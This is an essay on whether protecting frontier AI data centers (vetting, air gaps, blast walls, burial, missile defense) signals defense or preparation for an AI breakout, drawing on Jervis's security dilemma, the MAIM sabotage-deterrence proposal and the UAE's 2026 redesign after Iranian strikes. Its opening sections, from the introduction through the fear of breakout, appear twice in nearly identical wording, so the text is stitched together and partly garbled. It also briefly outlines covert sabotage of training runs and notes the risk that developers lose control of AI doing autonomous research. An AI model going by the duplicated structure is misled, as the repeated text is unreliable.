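# Telling defensive protection of AI facilities from preparation for a breakout

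## Why guarding an AI facility can alarm a rival

An AI site is a data center or campus that trains or runs the most capable AI models, together with its power, cooling and network links. The companies and states that own these sites have ordinary reasons to guard them: thieves want to steal the models, saboteurs may want to disable the machines, and a wartime enemy may want to destroy the buildings. So owners vet their staff, disconnect computers from outside networks and build power plants nearby, and they may consider air defense and reinforced concrete. A rival government that sees the construction has to guess its purpose. The owner may be protecting something valuable, as a refinery's owner would, or preparing a breakout, which is a rapid, unilateral push for a decisive AI advantage, completed before rivals can stop it.

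Scholars of international relations have long studied how guarding forts, navies and missiles can alarm a rival, a problem they call the security dilemma. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) makes this problem more acute in AI policy by arguing that states can deter one another from breakouts by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. If governments accept that argument, a state that protects its data centers also weakens its rivals' ability to deter it.

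### What there is to guard

The core of a site is its chips, specialized processors that number in the hundreds of thousands at the largest campuses. An internal network connects them so that they can train one model together, and separate links connect the campus to the outside world. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are expensive to produce but take up little storage, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model of one trillion numbers, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

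The rest of the site keeps the chips running. A hypothetical training site that draws 1 gigawatt (the example campus) uses about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling plant has to remove for as long as the chips run. An attacker can therefore do different kinds of harm. Copying the weights gives the attacker the model but doesn't interrupt the owner's work. Cutting the power or cooling stops the work but gives the attacker nothing, and the owner can resume from the last saved copy once the site is running again. Destroying the chips does the owner far more harm, because replacements are expensive and slow to arrive.

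### The security dilemma

Most later writers use the account that the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He observed that steps one state takes for its own safety often make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but states rarely have such purely defensive options. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

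Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before responding, but one that a single surprise could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign.

Two variables decide how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, which Jervis divided into questions of spending and timing. If a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense, arms races tend to die down, because each side can restore its safety with a smaller increase than its rival's. If striking first beats waiting, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. The second variable is offense-defense distinguishability, meaning how well outsiders can tell measures that only protect from measures that help a state attack or dominate. Together they give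 four combinations, shown here from the point of view of a state that wants only safety.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell the two apart** | Doubly dangerous. The state has to buy the same arms as an aggressor, and attacking is the best way to protect what it has. | The dilemma persists in a milder form. The state gains more safety than it takes from others and can react slowly, but the kind of arms it buys shows nothing about its aims. |
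| **Outsiders can tell the two apart** | No dilemma, but real danger. The state can show its aims by buying only protection, and it gets warning of others' plans. Protection is costly, and the temptation to strike remains. | Doubly stable. The state protects itself without alarming anyone, and aggressors give themselves away by what they build. |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right box and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. He added that trenches and machine guns in fact heavily favored the defender in 1914, so the powers could have been in the safest box if their leaders had understood their own weapons. Instead, the leaders believed that attackers had the advantage and acted on that belief.

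Jervis also cautioned that defensive measures can be hard to tell from offensive ones. Hitler built a line of forts just as France did, and Churchill recorded the German foreign minister's explanation in 1936 that once the western forts stood, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter Germany and would change their policies. Egypt's anti-aircraft weapons in 1973 seemed defensive because they had to wait for Israeli planes to come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked without them. In both cases the protection held off those who would have interfered, and a rival might suspect the same of a well-guarded AI site. Jervis still thought some measures could be told apart. Fixed fortifications and warning systems do little except protect, and for most other measures an observer can at least ask which use predominates.

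### Why a rival would fear a breakout

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear policy, where it means a rapid move from permitted nuclear activities to a bomb. The AI version usually involves automating AI research. Suppose a developer's model can do the work of the developer's own researchers. The developer runs thousands of copies at once, and they design a better model, which then takes over the design of the next one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this an intelligence recursion and defines it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people.

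A rival fears the gap that could open. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month. A three-month lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace if a decade's work took a year, and thirty years if it took a month. A state with that kind of lead might field missile defenses, drones or cyberweapons that others cannot answer, and perhaps neutralize their nuclear deterrents. Promises of good behavior would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort in American assurances. They add that even allies would fear that a developer who hands research over to machines at that speed may lose control of the result.

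There are good reasons to doubt the extreme version. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most valuable tasks) would not free any state from nuclear vulnerability. An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender can add decoys, move forces at random and take control systems off the network. I know of no easy answer to his military argument, and the debate has not produced one, because it concerns a technology that nobody has yet seen at work.

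## Why guarding an AI facility can alarm a rival

An AI site is a data center or campus that trains or runs the most capable AI models, together with its power, cooling and network links. The companies and states that own these sites have ordinary reasons to guard them, including the risks of model theft, sabotage and wartime attack. They vet their staff, disconnect computers from outside networks and build power plants next door, and they may consider air defense and reinforced concrete. A rival government that sees the construction has to guess its purpose. The owner may simply be protecting something valuable, as a refinery's owner would, or may be preparing a breakout, which is a rapid, unilateral push for a decisive AI advantage, completed before rivals can stop it.

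Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma and have long studied it in forts, navies and missiles. It is acute in AI policy because of a proposal for deterring breakouts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that states can deter one another from breakouts by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Where governments think that way, a wall that protects a data center also weakens a rival's threat of sabotage.

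### What there is to guard

The core of a site is its chips, specialized processors that number in the hundreds of thousands at the largest campuses. An internal network connects them so that they can train one model jointly, and separate links connect the campus to the outside world. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Although the weights are expensive to produce, anyone who copies them has the model, and the file is small. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

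The rest of the site keeps the chips running. A hypothetical training site (the example campus) draws 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling plant has to remove for as long as the chips run. An attacker can therefore do different kinds of harm. Copying the weights doesn't interrupt the work. Cutting the power or cooling stops the work but gives the attacker nothing, and the owner can resume from the last saved copy once service is restored. Destroying the chips does the owner far more damage, because replacements are expensive and slow to arrive.

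### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account. It starts from the observation that steps one state takes for its own safety often make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without worrying anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such a harmless option. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

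Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before responding, but a state that one surprise could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign.

Two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, which Jervis split into questions of money and timing. If a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense, arms races tend to die down, because each side can restore its safety with a smaller increase than the one that worried it. If striking first is better than waiting, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. The second variable is offense-defense distinguishability, meaning how well outsiders can tell purely protective measures from those that help a state attack or dominate.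 Together the variables give four combinations, shown here from the point of view of a state that wants only safety.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell the two apart | Doubly dangerous. The state has to buy the same arms as an aggressor, and attacking is the best way to protect what it has. | The dilemma persists in a milder form. The state gains more safety than it takes from others and can react slowly, but the kind of arms it buys shows nothing about its aims. |
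| Outsiders can tell the two apart | No dilemma, but real danger. The state can show its aims by buying only protection, and it gets warning of others' plans. Protection is costly, and the temptation to strike remains. | Doubly stable. The state protects itself without alarming anyone, and aggressors give themselves away by what they build. |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right box and that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. He added that trenches and machine guns in fact heavily favored the defender in 1914, so the powers could have been in the safest box if their leaders had understood their own weapons. Instead, the leaders acted on the belief that the attacker had the advantage.

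Jervis also recognized that defensive measures can help an attacker. Hitler built a line of forts just as France did, and Churchill recorded the German foreign minister's explanation in 1936 that once the western forts were built, the countries of Central Europe would realize France could not enter Germany and would change their policies. Egypt's anti-aircraft weapons in 1973 could only hit Israeli planes that came within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked without them. In both cases the protection held off those who would have interfered, and a rival might suspect the same of a well-guarded AI site. But Jervis did not think every measure was ambiguous, since fixed fortifications and warning systems do little except protect, and for most other measures an observer can at least ask which use predominates.

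### Why a rival would fear a breakout

The word "breakout" comes from nuclear policy, where it means a dash from permitted nuclear activities to a bomb. Scenarios for an AI breakout usually involve automating AI research. Suppose a developer's model can do the work of its human researchers. The developer could run thousands of copies at once to design a better model, which would then design the next one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an intelligence recursion and define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people.

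A rival fears how far behind it could fall. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month. A three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of research at the old pace in the first case, and thirty years in the second. A state with that kind of lead might field missile defenses, drones or cyberweapons that others cannot counter, and perhaps cancel their nuclear deterrents. Promises of good behavior would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort in American assurances. They add that even allies would fear that a developer who hands research over to machines at that speed may lose control of the result.

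There are good reasons to doubt the extreme version. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a broad range of important tasks) would not free any state from nuclear vulnerability. An attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, while the defender can add decoys, move forces at random and take control systems off the network. This is a strong argument about what AGI could do, but it settles much less about how governments will act, because stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, as Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, observes in the same volume. A government that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent next year has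 the same motive to attack as one that is right, and Jervis's reading of 1914 suggests that such mistakes are not far-fetched.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and two colleagues called their regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and his colleagues argued that the AI powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is comparatively easy, and they wanted states to keep it that way.

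A state can sabotage a rival's AI project in escalating steps. The first is espionage, by which intelligence agencies learn what the project is doing and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with the weights or training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, the state can turn to open cyberattack, for instance on the chips' cooling or a nearby power plant, and accept that the victim will notice. Physical strikes on data centers are a further escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues thought them probably unnecessary, but data centers were physically attacked in 2026. The final step is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens things unrelated to AI.

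A rival trying to stop an AI project has reason to escalate step by step. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, explains that each step gives the target a chance to back down, and that an attacker who does not know what will work can try milder methods before violent ones. Good staff vetting and secure networks take away the covert methods, so a rival who still wants to stop the project has only overt ones left.

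Vulnerability is central to the scheme because the threat is mostly one of denial: the project will fail. (The alternative, punishment, leaves the project alone and makes its owner suffer elsewhere.) If nobody can disable a site, nobody can deter its owner by threatening to disable it. A small calculation shows how much hangs on this. Let $p$ be the chance that sabotage stops the breakout, $V$ the value of success to the state attempting it, and $C$ what failure costs that state beyond what it would have lost by giving up voluntarily. On average the attempt pays when

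$$(1-p)V > pC, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{V}{V+C}.$$

If a state would gain nine times as much from a successful breakout as it would lose from a failed one, the threat of sabotage deters it only if sabotage would work more than 90 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance is enough to deter. If hardening the site lowers the chance to 85 percent, the threat no longer deters, even though sabotage would still very likely succeed. Real governments do not calculate this way, and nobody knows the numbers. But the larger the prize, the less protection it takes to undermine deterrence, so a rival who believes the prize is very large will be alarmed by even modest protection.

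Nuclear strategists also found that defenses can threaten a rival. Jervis notes that hardening a missile silo is purely defensive because it does not make a first strike easier, whereas defending cities threatens the other side because a state whose people are safe from retaliation can attack. Some arms controllers therefore accepted anti-missile systems around missile fields but opposed them around cities. Whether a hardened data center is more like the silo or the defended city depends on what runs inside it. Protecting a site that serves ordinary customers preserves a business, but protecting one where AI is recursively improving AI removes what a rival may regard as the only remaining way to stop that process. Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, states should avoid the kinds of hardening against sabotage that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

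### Would the threat work?

Critics of MAIM dispute almost every term of that inequality. On the value of success, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) must bring domination. They argue that progress may come without a sudden jump, and that the state that is behind may steal the leader's weights and catch up. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their essay, counted stealing weights as a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states. On that view, even protecting weights from theft takes away one of a rival's ways to narrow the gap.

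MIRI's team focuses on whether sabotage can stop AI development. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference and restart from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. An attack on computers of different makes, run by different organizations, would face the same problem, and owners can always shut the machines down before it spreads. In the tabletop exercises that the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly. The sample of games is small, as the essay notes, but the technical argument doesn't depend on it. Sabotage can delay a project much more easily than stop it, and a delay may not outweigh the prospect of what looks like permanent security.

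The cost of failure looks small too. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, pointed out that a state that halts its program loses roughly what it would lose in a successful attack. In the calculation above, $C$ is then close to zero, and sabotage deters only if it is certain. The solution is to raise $C$ by also threatening punishment, which is at the top of the ladder. MIRI draws that conclusion and considers the result far more dangerous than the regime Hendrycks and colleagues described.

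A rival may also not dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader deciding whether to cripple an American training run has to weigh the risk of later domination against the risk of immediate nuclear war, and may prefer to wait. He may also not know when to act, because AI research is automated gradually and, unlike a nuclear launch, gives a foreign government no obvious moment to say that a line has been crossed. MIRI adds that the distance between accepted uses, such as autonomous programming, and a decisive weapon may be very short. The argument for deterrence is also circular if a state needs inspections to tell whether the line has been crossed, but can get them only by threatening to attack when it is.

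Hendrycks and Khoja answered most of these objections in September 2025. They argue that many of them are about racing to superintelligence, since bad intelligence and sudden advances would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. Rehman and colleagues call threatening sabotage "unilateral and coercive"; Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this describes the bid for dominance, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. They reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation because sabotage is preemption, closer to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program, and can deter even when nobody can prove who did it. They say there would be time to respond, since most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence. They also think red lines can stay somewhat vague, because no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody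 has published exactly which cyberattack would bring a military response.

The reply about racing seems right, and it means the danger of sabotage does not depend on governments adopting anyone's theory. The reply about attribution answers an objection to MAIM as a copy of MAD, but a saboteur still has to fear that the victim will correctly guess who did it and retaliate. Vagueness may restrain a state that is planning a recursion, but it also leaves an honest builder unable to tell which wall or power plant will count as crossing the line, a problem Hendrycks and Khoja do not address.

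### What hardening means to the other side

The two camps give opposite advice on protection. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival refuses demands for transparency, ignores milder acts of sabotage and hardens its project instead, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative American strategy of hardening AI development, concealing its state and committing to massive retaliation against any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. Chinese officials can therefore read some American analysts proposing a course of action as a way to deter attack, and others treating it as close to proof of a breakout.

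RAND's writers have moved toward protection for less confrontational reasons. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient so that the country can get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster. They state that this is not a plan for winning the race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, pairs resilience with mutual restraint. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that such measures need not alarm anyone because most of what protects an AI ecosystem adds little offensive military power. He concedes that a state cannot maximize both protection, to deter attack, and vulnerability, to reassure rivals.

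Mueller is right about ordinary military power, since fortifying a building does not help a state invade anyone. His argument is weaker when a rival expects the building to produce the decisive weapon. The inference that Hendrycks and Khoja draw is also limited, because it concerns a state that hardens its facilities late in a confrontation, after warnings and refusals. A rival can infer rather little from hardening that is done early or against terrorists. Mueller mentions another innocent reason for it. In a war over Taiwan, either side might strike the other's data centers to weaken its economy or its army, for reasons unrelated to a race to AGI. A cautious owner would want protection against those strikes too, and much of it would look the same in satellite images as protection for a breakout.

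Protection can alarm a rival even if MAIM fails as a system of deterrence. A government has a reason to act early if it believes a breakout is possible, thinks sabotage might still prevent it, and sees protection being built that will soon make sabotage harder. If it has misread the site, it will attack a project that threatened nobody, and the owner will then harden everything it has left. If critics are right that threats do not deter reliably, the danger is if anything greater, because states that fear a breakout are more likely to have to choose between attacking and doing nothing. Doing nothing can also be the wrong choice, because a rival may mistake a real breakout for routine security. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns of both kinds of error. A planner who orders a blast wall therefore has to weigh how a rival will interpret it against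 the protection it provides, even if the planner thinks MAIM is nonsense.

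## Sorting protective measures by the attack they stop

A concrete wall around a transformer yard can stop a truck bomb, but not a hacker, a bribed engineer, or a ballistic missile, which comes in over the top. The planner who ordered the wall and a foreign analyst who sees it in a satellite photograph both know this, whatever else they disagree about. For each protective measure, both can ask which attacker it stops, and then which steps of the sabotage ladder it denies a rival.

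Five kinds of attacker cover most cases. A thief is an outsider who wants to steal the weights or chips to use or sell. An insider already has access, and may act for money, under pressure or out of conviction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher who returns to a hostile country, where officials won't let him leave until he hands over company secrets. They also worry about employees who believe model weights ought to be free. A terrorist wants to cause damage and get attention, and has explosives, rifles and small drones. A state hacker works for an intelligence service or a cyber command and can steal or disrupt from another continent. A state missile force can hit the buildings with military drones, cruise missiles or ballistic missiles.

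### What each measure stops

Most measures stop some of these attackers and have no effect on the others. The grades are rough judgments, and "partly" means the measure makes the attack harder or limits the damage.

| Measure | Thief | Insider | Terrorist | State hacker | State missile force | What a rival loses from the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting and two-person rules | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | Recruited spies and saboteurs |
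| Strict limits on copying weights | Mostly | Mostly | No | Partly | No | Theft of the weights |
| Fences, guards and vehicle barriers | Mostly | No | Mostly | No | No | Agents who enter on foot, and little else |
| Air gap (no network connection to the outside) | Partly | No | No | Mostly | No | Remote espionage and most cyberattacks on the training network |
| Copies of the model stored elsewhere | No, adds targets | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Lasting damage from anything short of destroying the chips |
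| On-site power and spare cooling | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Cyberattacks on the public grid |
| Drone jamming and short-range interceptors | No | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Cheap drone strikes |
| Blast walls and reinforced concrete | No | No | Mostly | No | Partly | Near misses and small warheads |
| Long-range missile defense | No | No | No | No | Partly | Small missile strikes |
| Deep burial | No | No | Mostly | No | Mostly | Most strikes on the chips themselves |
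| Dispersal over several sites | No, adds targets | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | The chance to stop the work with one strike |

Measures against thieves, insiders and hackers mostly take away a rival's covert options, while measures against missiles take away its options for attacking the facility by force. Nothing an owner can build stops a rival from resorting to wider hostilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a rival could threaten these long before a buried data center came online.

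Hendrycks and colleagues' sample ladder puts the theft of weights on the same step as covert attacks that degrade training, so even limits on copying weights remove part of that step.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes this reasoning further, arguing that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, and a state that wanted to uphold it might have to risk nuclear war. On this view, a site with superb computer security and no air defense is the dangerous one, because a rival can only fire missiles or give up. The argument is sound for a site that can keep out a major power's hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone will have such a site soon, because they think that level of security could take years of extreme effort and would drive out the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.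 Until then, good ordinary security makes cyberattack and sabotage harder for a rival but still possible.

### The example campus

Whether an owner would pay for a measure depends on what the site is worth and who threatens it, so the calculations need a specific site. The example is a hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus whose chips train one model with 2 terabytes of weights. The host country is at peace but has one serious rival, with a skilled cyber command and enough accurate missiles to hit any building above ground. The rival doesn't know whether the owner is planning a breakout.

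The campus is also assumed to cost $30 billion. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026) gives that price for a real cluster of the same size, the first phase of the Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi.

### The marginal test

The analyst should next ask whether an owner who feared only theft and terrorism would pay for the measure. If so, buying it shows very little about the owner's plans. If not, the owner must have another reason, which the analyst should look for. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar line for information security. They want developers to withstand well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but not to try to withstand the most capable states, partly because they expect that trying would make sabotage more likely.

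The test is a question about money. Let $q_0$ be the yearly chance of a loss to thieves or terrorists without the measure and $q_1$ the chance with it. If the loss would be $L$ and the measure costs $c$ a year, the owner should buy it when

$$(q_0 - q_1)\,L > c.$$

Vehicle barriers are easily worth buying to stop truck bombs, though they would do nothing against a missile attack. Suppose the campus faces a 1 in 500 chance each year of a truck bomb that would do $3 billion of damage, and barriers would stop four in five such attacks. They would then save an average of $4.8 million a year. If they cost $1 million a year, the owner should buy them, even if the attack were only a quarter as likely.

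Deep burial fails the test just as clearly. Suppose that putting the campus underground doubles its price, which adds $3 billion a year over a ten-year life. Even if burial protected the site completely, it would pay for itself only if terrorists would otherwise destroy a campus like this about once a decade. Counting lost business might triple the loss and lower the break-even rate to once in thirty years, which is still far more often than a peacetime industrial owner should expect. Doubling may also be too low an estimate, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect a buried frontier project to cost several hundred billion dollars in all. The answer depends on the price, though. Reuters mentions data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe, and an owner who finds a suitable underground space that already exists may have ordinary reasons to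 use it.

An air gap remains ambiguous because it protects against both theft and sabotage. An owner worried about a criminal gang can probably rely on cheaper controls on what leaves the network, and would not accept the daily inconvenience of full isolation. But if the thief may be a foreign intelligence service, even an owner who fears only theft may well pay for an air gap, which also keeps out hackers who would degrade the training run. A better cost estimate would not resolve the ambiguity, because the same agency may want to steal the model this year and sabotage its successor the next.

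A measure can fail the test for reasons unrelated to attackers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that American developers build their own power plants to bypass the queue for a grid connection. That would be a good reason even if there were no saboteurs. The test also helps the analyst judge the owner's motive, but it doesn't measure what the rival has lost. Limits on copying weights pass easily, yet they still deprive a rival of a chance to catch up through spying. A planner who wants to avoid causing alarm has to consider both the owner's motive and the rival's loss.

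### Why "defensive" is the wrong word

None of the measures in the table can hurt anyone outside the fence, apart from stray interceptor debris. That alone does not show that they are all defensive or that a rival has no grounds for complaint. Governments had this argument about missile defense in the 1960s. The Soviet Union held that such defenses were harmless, but in 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited them.

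According to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, US defense secretary Robert McNamara told Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at the 1967 Glassboro summit that defenses against ballistic missiles could provoke an arms race, and perhaps even a first strike on the country that built them. Kosygin rejected the reasoning. McNamara's argument does sound perverse, since an interceptor only destroys a weapon that is on its way to kill people.

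A made-up example shows what worried McNamara. Two states have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. One of them then builds 90 interceptors around its cities, each able to stop one warhead. If that state waits to be attacked, 910 warheads get through. If it attacks first, the other side has only 100 warheads left to fire back, and 10 get through. Ten would still be a catastrophe, but a leader who thought war was coming anyway might prefer ten to 910. The interceptors are useful mainly to a state that strikes first, so the rival has good reason to fear them whatever their owner intends.

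The rival can build more missiles to overwhelm the defenses, or it can strike before the defenses are ready. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) says the first response leads to an arms race.

The United States and the Soviet Union ended their talks on 26 May 1972 by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each side agreed not to build a missile defense of its whole territory. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* gives the limits as one deployment area per country, with no more than 100 launchers (the original text allowed two areas, and a 1974 protocol cut them to one). Each side thus agreed to stay vulnerable so that the other would not feel threatened. In its analysis of the treaty, the US State Department explained that effective limits on defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely.

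The same reasoning carries over to an AI site if a rival relies on being able to disable it.

### Forbidding fortification

Hendrycks and colleagues call for states to agree formally not to fortify large data centers, on the model of the ABM Treaty. They don't think such fortification would work at present, because owners cannot defend buildings above ground from hypersonic missiles, and burying them would take years, during which saboteurs could attack the construction site. But they worry that mere rumors of a fortified data center could persuade a rival that a breakout is coming. An agreement would give each side reason to discount the rumors.

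That is a reasonable aim, but the treaty's history suggests that such an agreement would need, among other things, something to count. Inspectors could count launchers in satellite photographs and compare the total with the permitted 100. But concrete can be any thickness, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not say how much of it makes a fortress. An agreement could use the marginal test to draw a line, forbidding deep burial and long-range missile defense, which matter mainly against a state's missiles, while allowing fences, vetting and drone jamming. That would fit Hendrycks and colleagues' wish for strong security against terrorists and insiders.

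The agreement would also have to limit something besides protection. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Soviet negotiators in the ABM Treaty talks wanted to discuss only missile defenses, while the Americans insisted on at least starting on offensive weapons. The two sides signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles alongside the treaty. An AI agreement that banned fortification would naturally also limit what runs inside the building, such as fully automated AI research. Without that limit, an owner would agree to remain easy to sabotage and get only the rival's equal vulnerability in return. Some governments might accept that bargain, but companies with $30 billion campuses would probably lobby hard against it.

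Third parties are the hardest problem, because an agreement between two powers to stay vulnerable to each other also leaves them vulnerable to everyone else. The United States presented Sentinel, the missile defense it announced in 1967, mainly as protection against China, and when it left the ABM Treaty in 2002 it cited attacks by terrorists and rogue states. This is already a practical problem for data centers.

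A ban on fortifying big data centers may also be useful only for a limited time. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make these centers unnecessary for advancing the frontier. The ban would then protect very little.

### Owners with ordinary enemies

Hendrycks and Khoja go further than the original proposal by treating hardening as proof of hostile intent if the rival has already refused transparency and carried on despite milder sabotage. One way to test this claim is to ask whether an owner that was not planning a breakout might do the same.

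The United Arab Emirates comes close to providing one. In March 2026, after American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Brookings reports structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire suppression systems. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

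By September, six people familiar with the plans had told Reuters anonymously that the Emirati authorities were quietly redesigning the whole 5-gigawatt project, which includes Stargate UAE as its first part. The planned ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. The redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming, and was likely to add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to final, so the details may change.

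Almost every physical measure in the table appears on that list. An analyst in Beijing who applied the marginal test mechanically would flag several of them, since fear of theft and terrorism would not lead anyone to hollow out a mountain. But the owner has an obvious reason for them, because a neighbor has fired on data centers in its country and threatened this one by name. Protection sized for Iranian drones and missiles looks ordinary in Abu Dhabi but would look odd in Iowa, so the analyst also needs to ask who the owner's enemies are and how well they are armed.

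The Emirati case also gives reason to doubt that secrecy is a sign of guilt. G42, which leads the project, told Reuters that the specifics were under continuous review in line with the security expected of critical infrastructure, and did not elaborate. Publishing the positions of the interceptors would help Iran aim around them. An owner under attack will harden its facility and say little about it, and an outsider could easily mistake that combination for a refusal of transparency.

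Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, because their conditions also include refusing to negotiate and persisting despite sabotage by the rival state. The UAE has not been reported to have done either. But the sabotage condition weakens their inference as much as it helps. Suppose that the owner of the example campus is innocent and its chips begin to fail at a suspicious rate. The owner will investigate, find signs of tampering and tighten security, and is unlikely to invite in the people it suspects. A guilty owner would do the same. By carrying out the milder steps of the ladder, the rival has given an innocent owner a new, ordinary reason to harden the site, so it can learn little from the hardening that follows.

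The only part of the claim left is the owner's refusal to talk. An owner who fears Iran or spies can withhold information from the public and still give a worried government some private assurance about what the site is for. If an owner has a safe way to do this and repeatedly refuses, the refusal is informative, whether or not the site is protected.

### Whether protection can be classified at all

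An older objection to this approach is that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, governments hoped to ban the most offensive arms and asked technical commissions to identify them. The commissions could not agree, in part because delegates tended to find their own countries' weapons defensive. Britain and the United States, which had large battle fleets, defended the battleship and objected to the submarine, while several weaker naval powers took the opposite view. Jervis quotes Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who took part in the disarmament talks of those years, as saying that the answer depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at.

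A conference on data centers could go the same way. A state with empty deserts might call burying them aggressive and dispersing them innocent, while a small mountainous state would have good reason to argue the reverse.

Later critics have also attacked offense-defense theory, Jervis's familiar idea that an advantage for the attacker makes war more likely. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested it with statistical models of how often wars and lesser military disputes broke out across the international system over time. They asked whether shifts in the balance had an important effect, and whether the theory explained conflict better than its competitors. Their results cast doubt on the theory. This is a good reason not to promise that easily sabotaged data centers will keep the peace, or that fortified ones will end it. The results matter less to an analyst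 judging one site, who needs to know what a particular rival can still do to it rather than how the international system behaves on average over decades.

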